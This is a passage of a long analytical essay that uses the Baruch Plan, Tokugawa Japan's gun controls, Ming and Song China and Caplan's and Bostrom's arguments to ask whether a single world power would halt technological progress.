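The transfer would have taken place in stages, an idea that the American science administrator Vannevar Bush had worked out in November 1945. Control of raw materials came first and the surrender of the bombs last. Baruch promised that once the control system was working and the punishments were in place, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones, but he gave no date. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium resources early on, and the United States could then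 have withdrawn having given up little. They treat this as one of Baruch's changes, but the consultants' version already gave the United States much of the same advantage. Barnard and colleagues had made raw materials the Authority's first job and assured American readers that the country would be "in a favorable position" if the plan broke down during the transition.

Even if everything had gone well, the Authority would have controlled one technology and very little else. The United States would have stayed capitalist and the Soviet Union communist, each with its own army and aims in Europe and Asia. Baruch wanted to interfere as little as possible with existing economic arrangements. The Authority wouldn't have been a singleton even within its own field, because any large state could have seized the plants on its soil. Baruch partly recognized the difficulty when he said that a country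 giving up a winning weapon would need a guarantee against other weapons too, and perhaps against war itself. Only something much closer to a world government could have provided that guarantee.

Under the plan, however, atomic science would have kept advancing, with the Authority in the lead, while national governments would have lost the right to apply its most dangerous parts.

### Why the monopoly did not become domination

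The United States exploded its first three atomic bombs in the summer of 1945, one in a test and two over Japan. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, it had about 7 at the end of 1946, 13 at the end of 1947, 50 in 1948 and more than 100 in 1949. In January 1946, military planners chose 17 Soviet cities as targets and assumed they would need 98 bombs, with another 98 in reserve. At that rate of nearly six bombs per city, excluding the reserve, the stockpile at the end of 1946 would have been enough for one city.

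The planners didn't know this, because the size of the stockpile was a closely guarded secret. Truman himself was visibly shocked in 1947 when Lilienthal told him how few bombs there were.

Delivering atomic bombs was also difficult. None of the bases the bombers were to use had anywhere to store the bombs or the pits needed to load them. Soviet radar, fighters and anti-aircraft guns were improving. On the ground, the Soviet army kept 175 divisions after demobilization, whereas the Western powers had about 775,000 soldiers on the European continent. Zaidi and Dafoe think that an attack would probably have led to a general war, in which Soviet forces would have occupied Europe and parts of Asia for at least a year. They estimate that millions of Soviet citizens would have died, along with hundreds of thousands or even millions of people in allied countries. They admit that these estimates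 are crude.

Poor American intelligence on the Soviet atomic programme protected the Soviet Union. Planners didn't know where to find its widely scattered atomic plants, and they saw no great hurry. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the Manhattan Project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. He based this estimate partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, which he claimed in December 1945 had secured 97 per cent of output. Bush and another science administrator, James Conant, had warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, but secrecy rules kept them from making their case widely.

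Officials also thought the Soviet economy was too badly damaged for such a project. Yet the entire Manhattan Project cost the equivalent of about 7 per cent of Soviet output in 1946, by a calculation that Zaidi and Dafoe credit to the researcher Carl Shulman. The Soviet Union could also spread the expense over several years.

The United States also lacked the political will. The public was tired of war and wanted the troops home, and some policymakers thought that an unprovoked attack would violate American principles. Many in the government believed that diplomacy, alliances and economic aid could contain the Soviet Union.

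The bomb was of limited use even as a threat. Byrnes, at first a hawk, came to support international control in late 1945 after finding that the monopoly wasn't helping him in negotiations with Moscow. Wu argues that the bomb was too powerful to be usable for influencing other countries' alignment. Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and Hungary all became communist People's Republics while only the United States had the bomb, and the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin in 1948. The monopoly may still have deterred a Soviet invasion of Western Europe, though this is hard to establish either way, and deterring an invasion falls well short of governing the world.

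### The advocates of preventive war

Several people wanted to use the monopoly before it ended. Secretary of Defense James Forrestal wrote in 1947 that the years before any other power could attack America with weapons of mass destruction were "our years of opportunity". Generals including Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay favoured using force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. In *Struggle for the World* (1947), the political scientist James Burnham called for destroying the communist state through subversion, or for air strikes on military targets if subversion failed. In *If Russia Strikes* (1949), the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum that the United States would drop atomic bombs on Soviet atomic plants unless the Soviet Union accepted the Baruch Plan.

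Zaidi and Dafoe report that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, despite his pacifist and socialist sympathies, wanted the United States to threaten war as part of a plan for global peace. A man who heard one of his speeches remembered him going further and arguing that America should attack first with nuclear weapons. In this account, Russell said that the Soviet Union would soon have the bomb, that a war between the two powers would then come sooner or later and be infinitely more devastating than either world war, and that attacking first was the only way to prevent it.

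Threatening war differs greatly from attacking, and the only evidence that the speech proposed an attack is one listener's memory of it. A threat could have succeeded without any fighting, but only if Stalin had given in. Eliot's ultimatum had the same weakness, since it was meant to make the Soviet government accept a treaty and then carry it out. An attack wouldn't have required Soviet agreement, but it would have required bombs, targets and an army to occupy the country afterwards so that the survivors couldn't start again.

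The timing was also bad for advocates of preventive war. A strike could have prevented the most in 1946 and 1947, when the United States had a dozen bombs or fewer and knew little about where to drop them. By the time it had more than a hundred, the Soviet Union had the bomb too. Public support for such a war began to grow noticeably only after 1950.

### Why radical plans won support and then lost it

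Remarkably, a government with a monopoly on such a weapon formally offered to give it up. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute this to several conditions that coincided in 1945 and 1946. People expected atomic bombs to destroy cities and kill millions in any future major war. They had just lived through a catastrophic war and felt that ordinary politics had failed. The United States was backing the creation of new institutions such as the United Nations, so one more seemed possible. The scientists had great prestige, and most of them supported the consultants' report.

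This support was broad, but much of it was weak. In a September 1945 survey, about 70 per cent of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, although 90 per cent thought the country couldn't keep it for long. A month later, 67 per cent wanted the main countries to agree never to use atomic bombs in war, but only 17 per cent favoured control through the Security Council, which suggests that people liked the idea of a promise much more than a way to enforce it.

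Some powerful supporters of international control had other reasons for backing it. Byrnes wanted to keep atomic diplomacy inside the State Department. Others hoped to look responsive to public fears and to blame the Soviet Union if the talks failed. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the support of such "realists", who put national interest first, was valuable because they held high office but unreliable because they had at best a weak preference for international control.

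News of Soviet atomic spies broke in February 1946, before the consultants had finished, and considerably reduced support for the idea. Truman had lost interest by the middle of the year. By mid-1947 Oppenheimer, who had drafted most of the original proposal, was asking the American delegate to withdraw from the negotiations.

### Mistrust, or the wish to keep the lead

Mistrust between the two powers explains a good deal of the failure. American officials were worried by spies in their laboratories and Soviet pressure on Iran, Turkey and Eastern Europe. Soviet officials distrusted the United Nations because the United States and its allies had most of the votes. The physicist D. V. Skobel'tsyn, who advised the Soviet delegation, expected the United States to control any international authority. Inspectors would also have learned the locations of Soviet mines and plants, which American bomber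 crews needed to know. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine how any scheme could have been open enough to reassure Washington without Moscow regarding it as a threat to Soviet survival.

The other explanation is that the United States never meant to give up its lead. Baruch and his associates preferred no agreement to a softer one, because they expected to remain dominant in atomic weapons for decades. Groves told Congress in January 1946 that if there were to be atomic weapons in the world, the United States must have "the best, the biggest and the most". Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, complained that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium and thorium. Baruch, he said, was asking for information on both before deciding whether to continue.

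The wish to keep the lead explains Baruch's terms well, but better terms might have failed too. After Hiroshima, Stalin was fully committed to building a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin wouldn't have given it up. The Soviet papers in the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but didn't necessarily believe an agreement was possible or even desirable. There is less evidence about Soviet intentions than about American ones, and Gromyko was speaking with hindsight. Still, the evidence supports Zaidi and Dafoe's judgement that there were more than enough causes for the talks to fail. Even if Truman had offered to disarm first, he would still have had to deal with Stalin's programme.

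On either explanation, the United States needed cooperation from the Soviet government that it couldn't obtain with the bomb. The Baruch Plan required Soviet officials to let in foreign geologists, hand over their uranium and stop their own weapons work, and Americans couldn't do those things for them. Despite its monopoly, the United States couldn't stop the Soviet Union from building its own bomb. A country with a larger arsenal, better intelligence and an army able to occupy its rival might not have needed the rival's consent, so the case doesn't rule out that a large enough lead could be a decisive strategic advantage.

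## Tokugawa Japan and imperial China: unified rule and technology

The United States had the atomic bomb but no authority over Soviet mines and laboratories. The rulers of Tokugawa Japan and imperial China, by contrast, governed almost everyone around them, with or without a technological lead, and could try to decide which techniques those people used. Their history is evidence about whether political unity determines a society's technological level.

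Neither regime was a singleton, because outside powers could threaten both. Nomads from the Eurasian steppe repeatedly invaded China, and the Mongols and later the Manchus conquered all of it. The Tokugawa shoguns, a line of hereditary military rulers, governed Japan from 1603 until 1867, but they couldn't turn away the American warships that arrived in 1853. Their control at home was also incomplete, since more than 200 lords kept their own domains and armies. Two of those domains led the coalition that overthrew the shogunate.

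### Guns in the Japanese civil wars

According to the traditional account, Portuguese travellers brought the first matchlocks, guns fired with a burning cord, to Japan in 1543. Galindo García (2026), in *Tools and regalia*, notes that pirates and traders may have brought guns from Southeast Asia earlier. Either way, the weapon arrived during a long civil war, and Japanese smiths were making copies within two years. In 1552 guns were still rare enough that the shogun gave one to a powerful lord in the hope of winning his loyalty. In 1561 another lord had 1,200 at a single castle.

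In *A Giant Step Back* (1979), the historian Richard Watt says one side had 10,000 gunners at a battle in 1575. If he means Nagashino, that is probably too many. Galindo García thinks the winning army there had fewer guns than most accounts claim and too little training to fire in rotating volleys. But the use of guns was clearly growing. The Date family sent 250 foot soldiers to the invasion of Korea in 1592, 100 of them with guns. In 1600 it fielded a force more than ten times as large, and 45 per cent of the men were gunners.

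No central authority ordered any of this. Each lord bought guns because his enemies had them or soon would, much as farming spread because farmers won land from foragers. The lords cooperated mostly in alliances against other lords. The largest alliance won the battle of Sekigahara in 1600 and made its leader, Tokugawa Ieyasu, the master of Japan.

### The shogunate's controls

Ieyasu had to govern many of the lords he had just defeated, and his successors put the survival of their house ahead of almost everything else. In 1607 the shogunate made Nagahama, a leading gunsmithing town, the only authorized centre for making guns and gunpowder. Its smiths couldn't share their methods or sell a gun without first reporting to the authorities in Edo, the shoguns' capital. The shogunate later paid them a stipend whether or not they made guns, so that they wouldn't need secret customers.

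Other policies made rebellion harder. Lords had to leave their wives and heirs in Edo as hostages and travel there regularly with an expensive retinue, which used up money they could have spent on weapons. Guards on the main roads searched travellers to Edo for guns. In the 1630s the shogunate cut foreign trade to a few closely watched partners. It expelled the Portuguese and soon confined the Dutch to an island in Nagasaki harbour, so a lord couldn't easily buy guns abroad.

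### Did Japan give up the gun?

Noel Perrin, an English professor at Dartmouth College, made this period famous in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). He argued that the Japanese stopped using firearms for more than 200 years and returned to the sword, spear and bow. Kirkus Reviews called this "history's one instance of successfully turning back the clock". As Watt summarizes Perrin's argument, the main reason was that samurai, the hereditary warrior class, had spent their lives mastering the older weapons and hated being at the mercy of quickly trained peasants with guns. The government then restricted production until guns fell out of use.

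Perrin concluded from the episode that people can control a technology after they have invented it. He also thought Japan showed that an economy without growth could support a prosperous and civilized life. Watt doubted that an episode in a feudal, closed and unusually peaceful country could establish the first claim, and he couldn't see how it supported the second.

The more basic problem with Perrin's account is that the Japanese didn't give up guns. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, reports that Japanese historians have rejected it since the 1980s for lack of evidence, although English-language writers on gun control still repeat it. Local records show that villagers had many guns, which they used to hunt and to protect crops from boars and deer. In 1687, villagers in the Matsumoto domain had more than 1,000 guns and the domain's warriors had 200. In the mountain villages of Shiiba,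 955 households had 436 guns in 1745 and 586 in 1836.

A rebellion in 1637–38 gave the authorities reason to fear these weapons. Thousands of villagers rose against their lords in the south-west, and the government needed a much larger army to defeat them. One of the lords then confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels in his territory. The shogunate removed him for failing to prevent the uprising, and in 1639 his replacement gave the guns back.

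The production figures also fit Perrin's story badly. Galindo García reports that gunsmiths in Sakai, who evidently kept working despite Nagahama's privilege, made about 290 guns a year in the 1620s and 2,500 a year in the 1660s. He links the peak to licensing, since new rules specified which guns villagers could lawfully have, which created demand for them. The industry shrank only later, from 67 gunsmiths in Sakai in 1695 to about 20 in 1715.

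His figures for Nagahama show a rise in matchlock production, not the decline he sees in them. Its smiths made 387 matchlocks in the 49 years from 1625 to 1673 and 284 in the nine years from 1706 to 1714, so the yearly average rose from about 8 to about 32. Both averages are tiny for a country with an estimated 150,000 to 200,000 guns in circulation, most of them left over from the civil wars.

### How gun control worked in the villages

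People had many guns but rarely shot one another, partly because they feared punishment. In 1610 the shogunate threatened to wipe out any village that used bows, spears or guns in a dispute over land or water. Enomoto also points out that unification reduced the need for weapons. Villagers had previously had to defend themselves against plunderers and hostile neighbours, but after unification the domains dealt with serious threats and courts settled many of the quarrels that people had once fought over.

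Lords and villagers also reached an informal understanding that neither would use guns against the other. Villagers protesting their taxes might fire a gun to signal to one another, but they rarely aimed at anyone, and lords knew that shooting protesters would damage their standing with everyone else they governed. Villages handled most of the daily work of gun control. In one case, a man asked to keep his gun for another year, but the villagers thought him selfish and gave it to someone more trustworthy.

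Cooperation therefore remained important after one family had defeated all its rivals, though it was now mostly between the shogunate and the lords, and between the lords and their villages. Edicts had little effect where cooperation was weak. For example, the shogunate ordered lords and magistrates around Edo to license hunters' guns in 1661 and had to repeat the order in 1675. Galindo García describes a tacit bargain in which lords made a show of obeying in public but applied the rules as they saw fit in their own domains, and the shogunate overlooked this as long as there was no open disorder.

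Perrin was closer to the truth about the quality of the guns. By 1643 the Japanese knew of the flintlock, which strikes a spark and needs no burning cord. A Dutch captain gave one to the shogun in 1721, but flintlocks remained gifts and objects of study. Warriors turned shooting with matchlocks into a refined martial art, with secret teachings and more than 200 scrolls of instruction, and carried decorated guns in processions. Villagers only needed a gun that could scare or kill a boar. With no war to fight, neither group had much reason to replace the matchlock.

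### Foreign guns and the end of the shogunate

The first push to modernize came from news that Britain had defeated China in the Opium War (1839–1842). Toru Hoya, a historian at the University of Tokyo, dates the introduction of Western gunnery drill to the period after that war. In 1853, Commodore Matthew Perry brought American warships into Edo Bay to demand that Japan open its ports, and the shogunate gave in the following year.

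In 1855 the shogunate planned to make 10,000 Dutch-type muskets, and contractors had finished 8,000 of them by 1861. By then, with the order still unfinished, the muskets were becoming outdated as better weapons arrived from the United States. Hoya reproduces a British comparison in which 20 men fired ten shots each at a large target. At 100 yards, they hit it 149 times with muskets and 189 times with newer Minié rifles. At 400 yards, they hit it 9 times with muskets and 105 times with the rifles.

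The old matchlocks did even worse. In 1865 the lord of Satsuma, a powerful domain in the south-west, watched experts in Japanese gunnery compete at 200 yards against an 11-year-old boy with an American breech-loading rifle. The experts mostly missed, and their few hits left faint white marks on the metal target, while the boy's bullets went halfway through it.

Japanese workshops couldn't make breech-loaders, so buyers had to import them. The shogunate was too weak to rearm the country alone and let the domains arm themselves, although some of them might turn against it. Satsuma bought about 6,600 guns through Nagasaki around 1867 and 1868. Satsuma and the Choshu domain then led the new government's forces in the war of 1868–69 that finished off the Tokugawa regime. Bostrom's point that rivals can overtake a stagnant state applies here, though the regime fell and the country kept its independence.

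### The Ming voyages and the inventive Song

China's Ming rulers abandoned their capacity for long ocean voyages. Between 1405 and 1433 they sent seven large fleets under the admiral Zheng He across the Indian Ocean, some as far as East Africa. Then the court stopped the voyages and let the ships decay. The fleets were very expensive, many officials disliked them, and the Mongols were a more urgent danger. A restored canal also carried grain to the capital, so the government had less need of seagoing ships.

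In a divided region, merchants or another ruler might have continued. But the Ming had banned private overseas trade in 1371 and did not relax the ban until 1567. Smugglers kept sailing, but they had no use for a fleet of that size. *Unified China and Divided Europe* (Ko, Koyama and Sng, 2018) quotes Jared Diamond, who generalizes from cases like this that in China "a decision by one despot could and repeatedly did halt innovation."

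The concentration of power that made the voyages easy to end had also made them possible. The Yongle emperor, the despot who began them, could gather ships, timber and sailors on a scale that no European king of the time could match. The Ming did not reject foreign techniques in general. In the 1520s their armies began to copy Portuguese cannon, which were obviously useful to them.

The Song dynasty (960–1279) is further evidence that unified rule is not enough to stop invention. A single court ruled most of the Chinese population for much of this period. Under the Song, Chinese craftsmen developed movable type, soldiers used gunpowder weapons, sailors navigated by magnetic compass, and the government issued paper money.

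But the Song didn't rule all of China. The Khitan, a people from the steppe, held some of its northern territory, and after 1005 the Song paid them silver and silk every year to keep the peace. The Jurchen, another northern people, took the whole north in 1127. Some Song inventiveness, especially with gunpowder, may have come from having dangerous neighbours. This explanation works less well for printing and paper money, and the Ming had dangerous neighbours too, so it doesn't clearly explain why the two dynasties differed. Their histories show that unified rule is compatible with very different technological records, but two cases are too few to isolate what caused the difference.

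### The argument that division favoured innovation

Many scholars think the more revealing comparison is with Europe, which nobody reunited after the fall of Rome. The historian Walter Scheidel argues in *Escape from Rome* (2019) that Europe's later economic rise depended on this failure, because it left many states competing. The economic historian Joel Mokyr puts more weight on ideas. He argues that a thinker who offended one ruler could move to another's territory or publish there, so no ruler could silence an unwelcome theory everywhere. He adds that educated Europeans wrote to one another across borders, which let a discovery in one country reach all the others.

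Christopher Columbus is the standard example of how an unusual project is more likely to find backing when there are several rulers. The king of Portugal refused to pay for his voyage, so Columbus got the money from Spain. Suppose any one ruler has a 20 per cent chance of backing such a project. If five rulers decide independently, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67 per cent. If the project succeeds, the other rulers can copy it.

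The calculation applies equally to good and bad projects. Five independent rulers are also more likely than one to build a terrible weapon, and if one does, the others may have to build it too. If the rulers share advisers and prejudices, their decisions aren't independent, and having several rulers is less of an advantage.

### Two studies of unity and division

Ko, Koyama and Sng ask why China was usually united and Europe wasn't, and what disadvantages each faced as a result. They count fewer than 80 states that ruled all or part of China between AD 0 and 1800. For 1,008 of those years, a single authority governed the land between the Mongolian steppe and the South China Sea. Europe had 37 states in AD 600 and 114 in 1300.

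Their explanation is the direction from which threats came. In their mathematical model, states have to raise enough tax to defend themselves. When a severe threat comes from one side, as the steppe nomads did in China, small states can't afford an adequate defence, but a large empire can. When smaller threats come from several sides, as in Europe, several centres of defence protect the frontiers better than a single distant capital.

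They test this with a statistical analysis of Chinese history. Each additional nomadic attack per decade was associated with a long-run increase of 6.3 to 8.3 percentage points in the probability of unification. China suffered 2.5 attacks per decade on average, so multiplying gives a difference of roughly 16 to 21 points compared with no attacks. Drought and cold often drove the nomads to attack, so the result is unlikely to merely reflect Chinese unity provoking the attacks.

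Ko and colleagues find that political unity and fragmentation each had advantages. A united China avoided wasteful competition between states, kept taxes lower, and its population grew faster in peacetime. But when the empire collapsed, the whole country collapsed with it. They count five wars before 1750 that killed more than five million people in China, compared with two in Europe, though they warn that all such figures are highly speculative.

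A region whose population grows faster could still end up behind if it later collapses. Suppose a hypothetical united region grows by 0.6 per cent a year for 200 years and then loses 35 per cent of its people. Its population is then about 2.15 times what it was at the start. A divided region that grows by only 0.4 per cent a year over the same 200 years, and avoids the collapse, reaches about 2.22 times its starting population.

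*The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, 2020) uses a simulation to test a different explanation, which Diamond made famous. He argued that mountains and other barriers divided Europe into natural compartments, while China's geography made conquest easier. The simulation divides the map into small cells that each begin as an independent state. Neighbouring states fight, and those with more productive land tend to win, but difficult terrain makes conquest harder. The researchers run the simulation many times with different features switched on or off to see which ones produce a large empire in China and many states in Europe.

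In the simulations, realistic terrain was enough to produce the historical pattern without differences in the land's productivity. But it wasn't necessary, because a simulation that relied on those differences also produced the pattern. Northern China has a large core of highly productive land from which a state could conquer its neighbours. These results show that either cause would have been sufficient, but not whether either was the actual cause.

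The two studies are about why power was united or divided, and neither counts inventions. Ko and colleagues examine wars, taxes, the locations of capitals and population growth, while Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues simulate the formation of states. The studies make it less likely that innovation caused Europe's division, since geography and nomads came first. The claim that division led to innovation still depends on the arguments of historians such as Mokyr and Scheidel.

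### Other explanations for Europe's rise

Europe's division alone does not explain the timing of the Industrial Revolution, because Europe had been divided for more than a thousand years before it, and for much of that time China was the more developed region. Division may have helped, but something else must have changed. Ko and colleagues list several candidates, including later marriage, better education, and a higher social status for inventors and entrepreneurs. Other historians stress Britain's coal and Europe's access to land in the Americas. Since all these conditions occurred together in one part of the world, it is very difficult to say how much each contributed.

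The conclusion also depends on which cases are compared. Comparing Ming China with Europe after 1492 suggests that political division helps technological progress, while comparing Song China with eleventh-century Europe supports unity, or at least does not count against it. India was politically divided for long periods without producing an industrial revolution. Japan's lords improved and spread the gun very quickly while fighting one another, but weapons are the technology one would most expect war to advance.

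War between divided states also destroyed much of what their competition produced. Europeans paid higher taxes than the Chinese, largely to fight one another, and the Thirty Years War was as deadly as the worst Chinese conflicts. Jean-Laurent Rosenthal and R. Bin Wong, whose work Ko and colleagues discuss, think these wars also led manufacturers to move into towns and use more capital. If so, Europe gained some of its later advantage by accident and with enormous losses, so its example is a weak argument for rivalry as a policy.

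### Forbidding a technology and having no need of it

Unified rule could hold back technology in two ways in these cases. A ruler may forbid a technology, much as the Ming forbade private overseas trade, or may lack a rival whose progress would make it necessary to keep up. Both applied in Tokugawa Japan. Licences and production controls helped determine how many guns there were and who had them, while the long peace better explains why nobody replaced the matchlock. The two also reinforced each other, because a shogunate that kept its lords poorly armed needed fewer new guns itself.

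Prohibition and a lack of rivals affect technology differently. A prohibition creates a gap wherever the ruler sees a danger, but it can leave related techniques untouched. It needs inspectors and informers, and people will evade it if they want the thing badly enough. A lack of rivals needs no enforcement and affects weapons most, since much of a weapon's value lies in being better than the enemy's. A higher-yielding rice or a cure for smallpox is worth having whether or not a neighbouring state has it too.

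If no outsiders remained, the lack of rivals would become permanent. Weapons would probably stop improving unless the ruler feared a rebellion. Other techniques could still advance if people had reasons to work on them, such as profit, curiosity or illness. A world government could keep some of the advantage that Mokyr sees in Europe by letting its provinces fund their own projects and shelter one another's dissidents, though the provinces would have that freedom only as long as the government allowed it.

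A world state would be less exposed to one weakness that Ko and colleagues find in united China, because no nomads would be left to bring it down. But the nomadic threat was also much of the reason China stayed united. A world state would need some other source of unity, and if it couldn't find one, rivals might reappear from within.

The shoguns had to reverse their controls on technology within a few years of foreigners arriving with better guns, because Japan needed to defend itself. A totalitarian world government would face no such outside pressure and could hold technology down indefinitely. Another government with the same power could forbid only a few dangerous techniques and fund the rest generously. Unified rule therefore doesn't determine the technological level, but it makes that level depend much more on what the ruler wants and knows. The Japanese learned what they had missed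 from Dutch traders, China's defeat and finally Perry's ships, but a world government would have no foreign examples to show that a ban was a mistake.

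## A permanent world state that rules by surveillance

In "The totalitarian threat", his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that the example of freer countries has been one of the main checks on totalitarian governments, and that a world government would remove it. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, on the other hand, gives a reason to build much of what Caplan fears. If a new invention could let a handful of people wreck civilization, stopping them might take a worldwide authority that can watch everyone. A dictatorship could use that authority's cameras and police, though Bostrom isn't proposing one.

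### Why totalitarian regimes were short-lived

Totalitarian rulers, as Caplan describes them, want to remake human beings into willing servants of the state, whereas an ordinary dictator mostly wants obedience. Hardly anyone wants to change that much, so totalitarian rulers rely on an official ideology, a single party, police terror and control of the media and the economy. In the twentieth century they killed more than 100 million civilians. Yet Nazi rule lasted only twelve years, the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its citizens after Stalin died in 1953, and China began to move away from totalitarianism soon after Mao died in 1976.

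Caplan thinks the weak point of these systems was succession rather than poor performance. He argues that Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and that conditions were comparatively good when the reforms began. Nikita Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers and told the party that Stalin had been a tyrant. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took over in 1985, began a moderate liberalization that he lost control of. In China, Deng Xiaoping gave most farming back to private hands. All three were party veterans who rose through the system and then changed it. A state that can defeat every rival could still change in this way, through value drift among its leaders.

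New leaders lost faith partly because they could see that people in other countries were richer and happier, and senior officials were the most likely to see this firsthand. A regime can cut itself off, as North Korea and Communist Albania did, but then it can't borrow foreign ideas and falls behind. Caplan expects such a regime's neighbours to overwhelm it eventually. A totalitarian state therefore must choose between exposing its future leaders to outside influence and becoming dangerously weak.

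The evidence for this is thin, as Caplan admits. There have been few such regimes, and he counts the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as basically one data point. North Korea also fits the claim poorly. According to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the Kim dynasty has ruled for 76 years, through two successions. The country is much poorer than South Korea, but it has nuclear weapons, a technology from the 1940s. A backward state may not need to keep up with its neighbours in everything if an old weapon is enough to deter them.

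### What changes under a world government

A totalitarian world government wouldn't face this choice. Its officials would have no freer country to envy, and no foreign army could take advantage of its backwardness. Stagnation might even make it safer because, as Caplan points out, "avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow than "avoid any change that might endanger the regime". The government could still choose to invent things.

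The Cato Institute's *cosmopolitan case against world government* treats global despotism as a worse but less likely danger than the loss of competition or of the chance to escape by emigrating. Caplan thinks the despotism would come later, because he expects any world government to begin democratically. He models its formation on the European Union, whose members gave up much of their sovereignty without being conquered. Other regions might copy it, and the resulting blocs might merge over several centuries. Alternatively, governments might tire of negotiating environmental treaties one at a time and set up a world agency that could pressure countries that refused to join. That agency would end up running much of its members' domestic policy. In both scenarios, independent states cooperate to create an authority that could later rule without their consent.

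Caplan doesn't think better surveillance would make totalitarian rule last much longer. After Stalin, the Soviet authorities kept the population in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The two-way "telescreen" in George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four* would catch more dissidents, but the main danger to the regime is an official who hides his doubts until he is in charge. Caplan worries more about brain scans or genetic tests that could keep sceptics out of the party, drugs that make people docile, and life extension that would remove a dictator's need for a successor. 80,000 Hours adds that an AI could keep pursuing a dictator's goals after his death.

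Caplan may be underrating surveillance here. A secret sceptic usually needs allies to reach the top and to change anything once there. If the police recorded every private conversation, officials with the same doubts would struggle to find one another. But whoever controlled the recordings could also become a threat, since they would know every other official's secrets.

### Caplan's probabilities

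Caplan estimates the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. He also says how the estimate would change under certain conditions.

| Condition | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| None (his overall estimate) | 5% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents decide how to use it | 3% |
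| The same screening exists, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries doesn't fall in the next thousand years | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

These estimates are one person's judgements, and he says they involve guesswork. No data set could produce them. They are still useful because they show which factors he thinks matter most. The number of countries changes his estimate by a factor of 250, while the control of genetic screening changes it by a factor of a little over three.

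A totalitarian world government presumably requires the number of countries to fall to one. His estimates of 25 per cent in that case and 5 per cent overall therefore imply about a 20 per cent chance of political unification (0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05), though he doesn't state this figure. (His 0.1 per cent may allow for a world regime that rules through nominally independent states.) Even after unification, he thinks lasting totalitarianism is less likely than not.

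80,000 Hours puts the risk of stable totalitarianism below 1 per cent over roughly the next century, and calls its own calculation highly simplified. Caplan's 5 per cent, if spread evenly over ten centuries, would be about 0.5 per cent per century, so the two estimates are closer than they look. However, the 80,000 Hours estimate includes regimes that dominate only a large part of the world, and Caplan's does not.

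In a 2008 Econlib post, Caplan wrote that he had never lost a night's sleep over the possibility. He still warned that people who want countries to unite against global threats should consider whether unification is the greater threat.

### Orwell's stalemate

Stagnation doesn't require a single world state. In *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, three totalitarian superstates, Oceania, Eurasia and Eastasia, divide the world and fight an endless war. No two of them together can conquer the third. Ordinary science has almost stopped. Officials who compare their country with its rivals find the same poverty and fear there, so the comparison gives them no reason to reform.

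Each state still has to keep up with the other two, but Caplan notes that this is much easier when those two are stagnating as well. The war may also help the rulers by sustaining ideological fervour. Orwell wrote that the states propped one another up "like three sheaves of corn". A single world government would lack this support. In a reader comment on an earlier Econlib post by Caplan (2005), Herb Kahler argued that a would-be world dictator would have no foreign enemy to use as an excuse for taking extraordinary powers.

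But the stalemate looks less stable than a singleton. The lords of sixteenth-century Japan were also locked in a long war, and they adopted the gun within a few decades because it helped them win. Orwell's states avoid this only because none of their weapons projects ever produces a decisive lead, which is a convenient assumption. Three states also have more chances to change than one. Suppose each totalitarian state has a 1 per cent chance per decade of ending up with a reforming leader. A single world state would then have a 90 per cent chance of getting through a century without one, while the chance that all three states would do so is 74 per cent. If one of the three did reform, officials in the other two would again have a better country to compare with their own.

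### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a large urn. White balls are beneficial technologies and grey ones are mixed blessings. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it can't put a ball back after drawing it.

His main example starts with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Making a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Suppose instead that anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard couldn't have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, and telling them would have spread the secret. Governments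 couldn't have removed all the glass, metal and batteries from the world either, so somebody would eventually have started destroying cities.

Bostrom calls the present mix of limited policing, limited global governance and widely varying motives the "semi-anarchic default condition". The motives matter because a few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. The vulnerable world hypothesis predicts devastation under this condition. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

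A civilization could be vulnerable in four ways:

- In a Type-1 vulnerability, mass destruction becomes too easy, as with Szilard's imaginary bomb. The more damage one attack can do, the less easy it has to be. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, civilization might survive. If they could make a germ that kills billions with the same effort, it probably wouldn't survive for long.
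- In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors have strong incentives to cause destruction, as with Bostrom's imagined weapon that rewards whichever state strikes first.
- In a Type-2b vulnerability, many people each do a little damage that adds up to a disaster. Bostrom imagines a climate so sensitive that ordinary emissions would warm it by 15 or 20 degrees.
- In a Type-0 vulnerability, a technology carries a hidden risk, and well-meaning people cause the disaster by accident. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo bomb test to yield 6 megatons, but they had misjudged how one form of lithium would react, and it yielded 15. A similar mistake about whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere might have ended life on Earth.

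### Why Bostrom turns to policing and world governance

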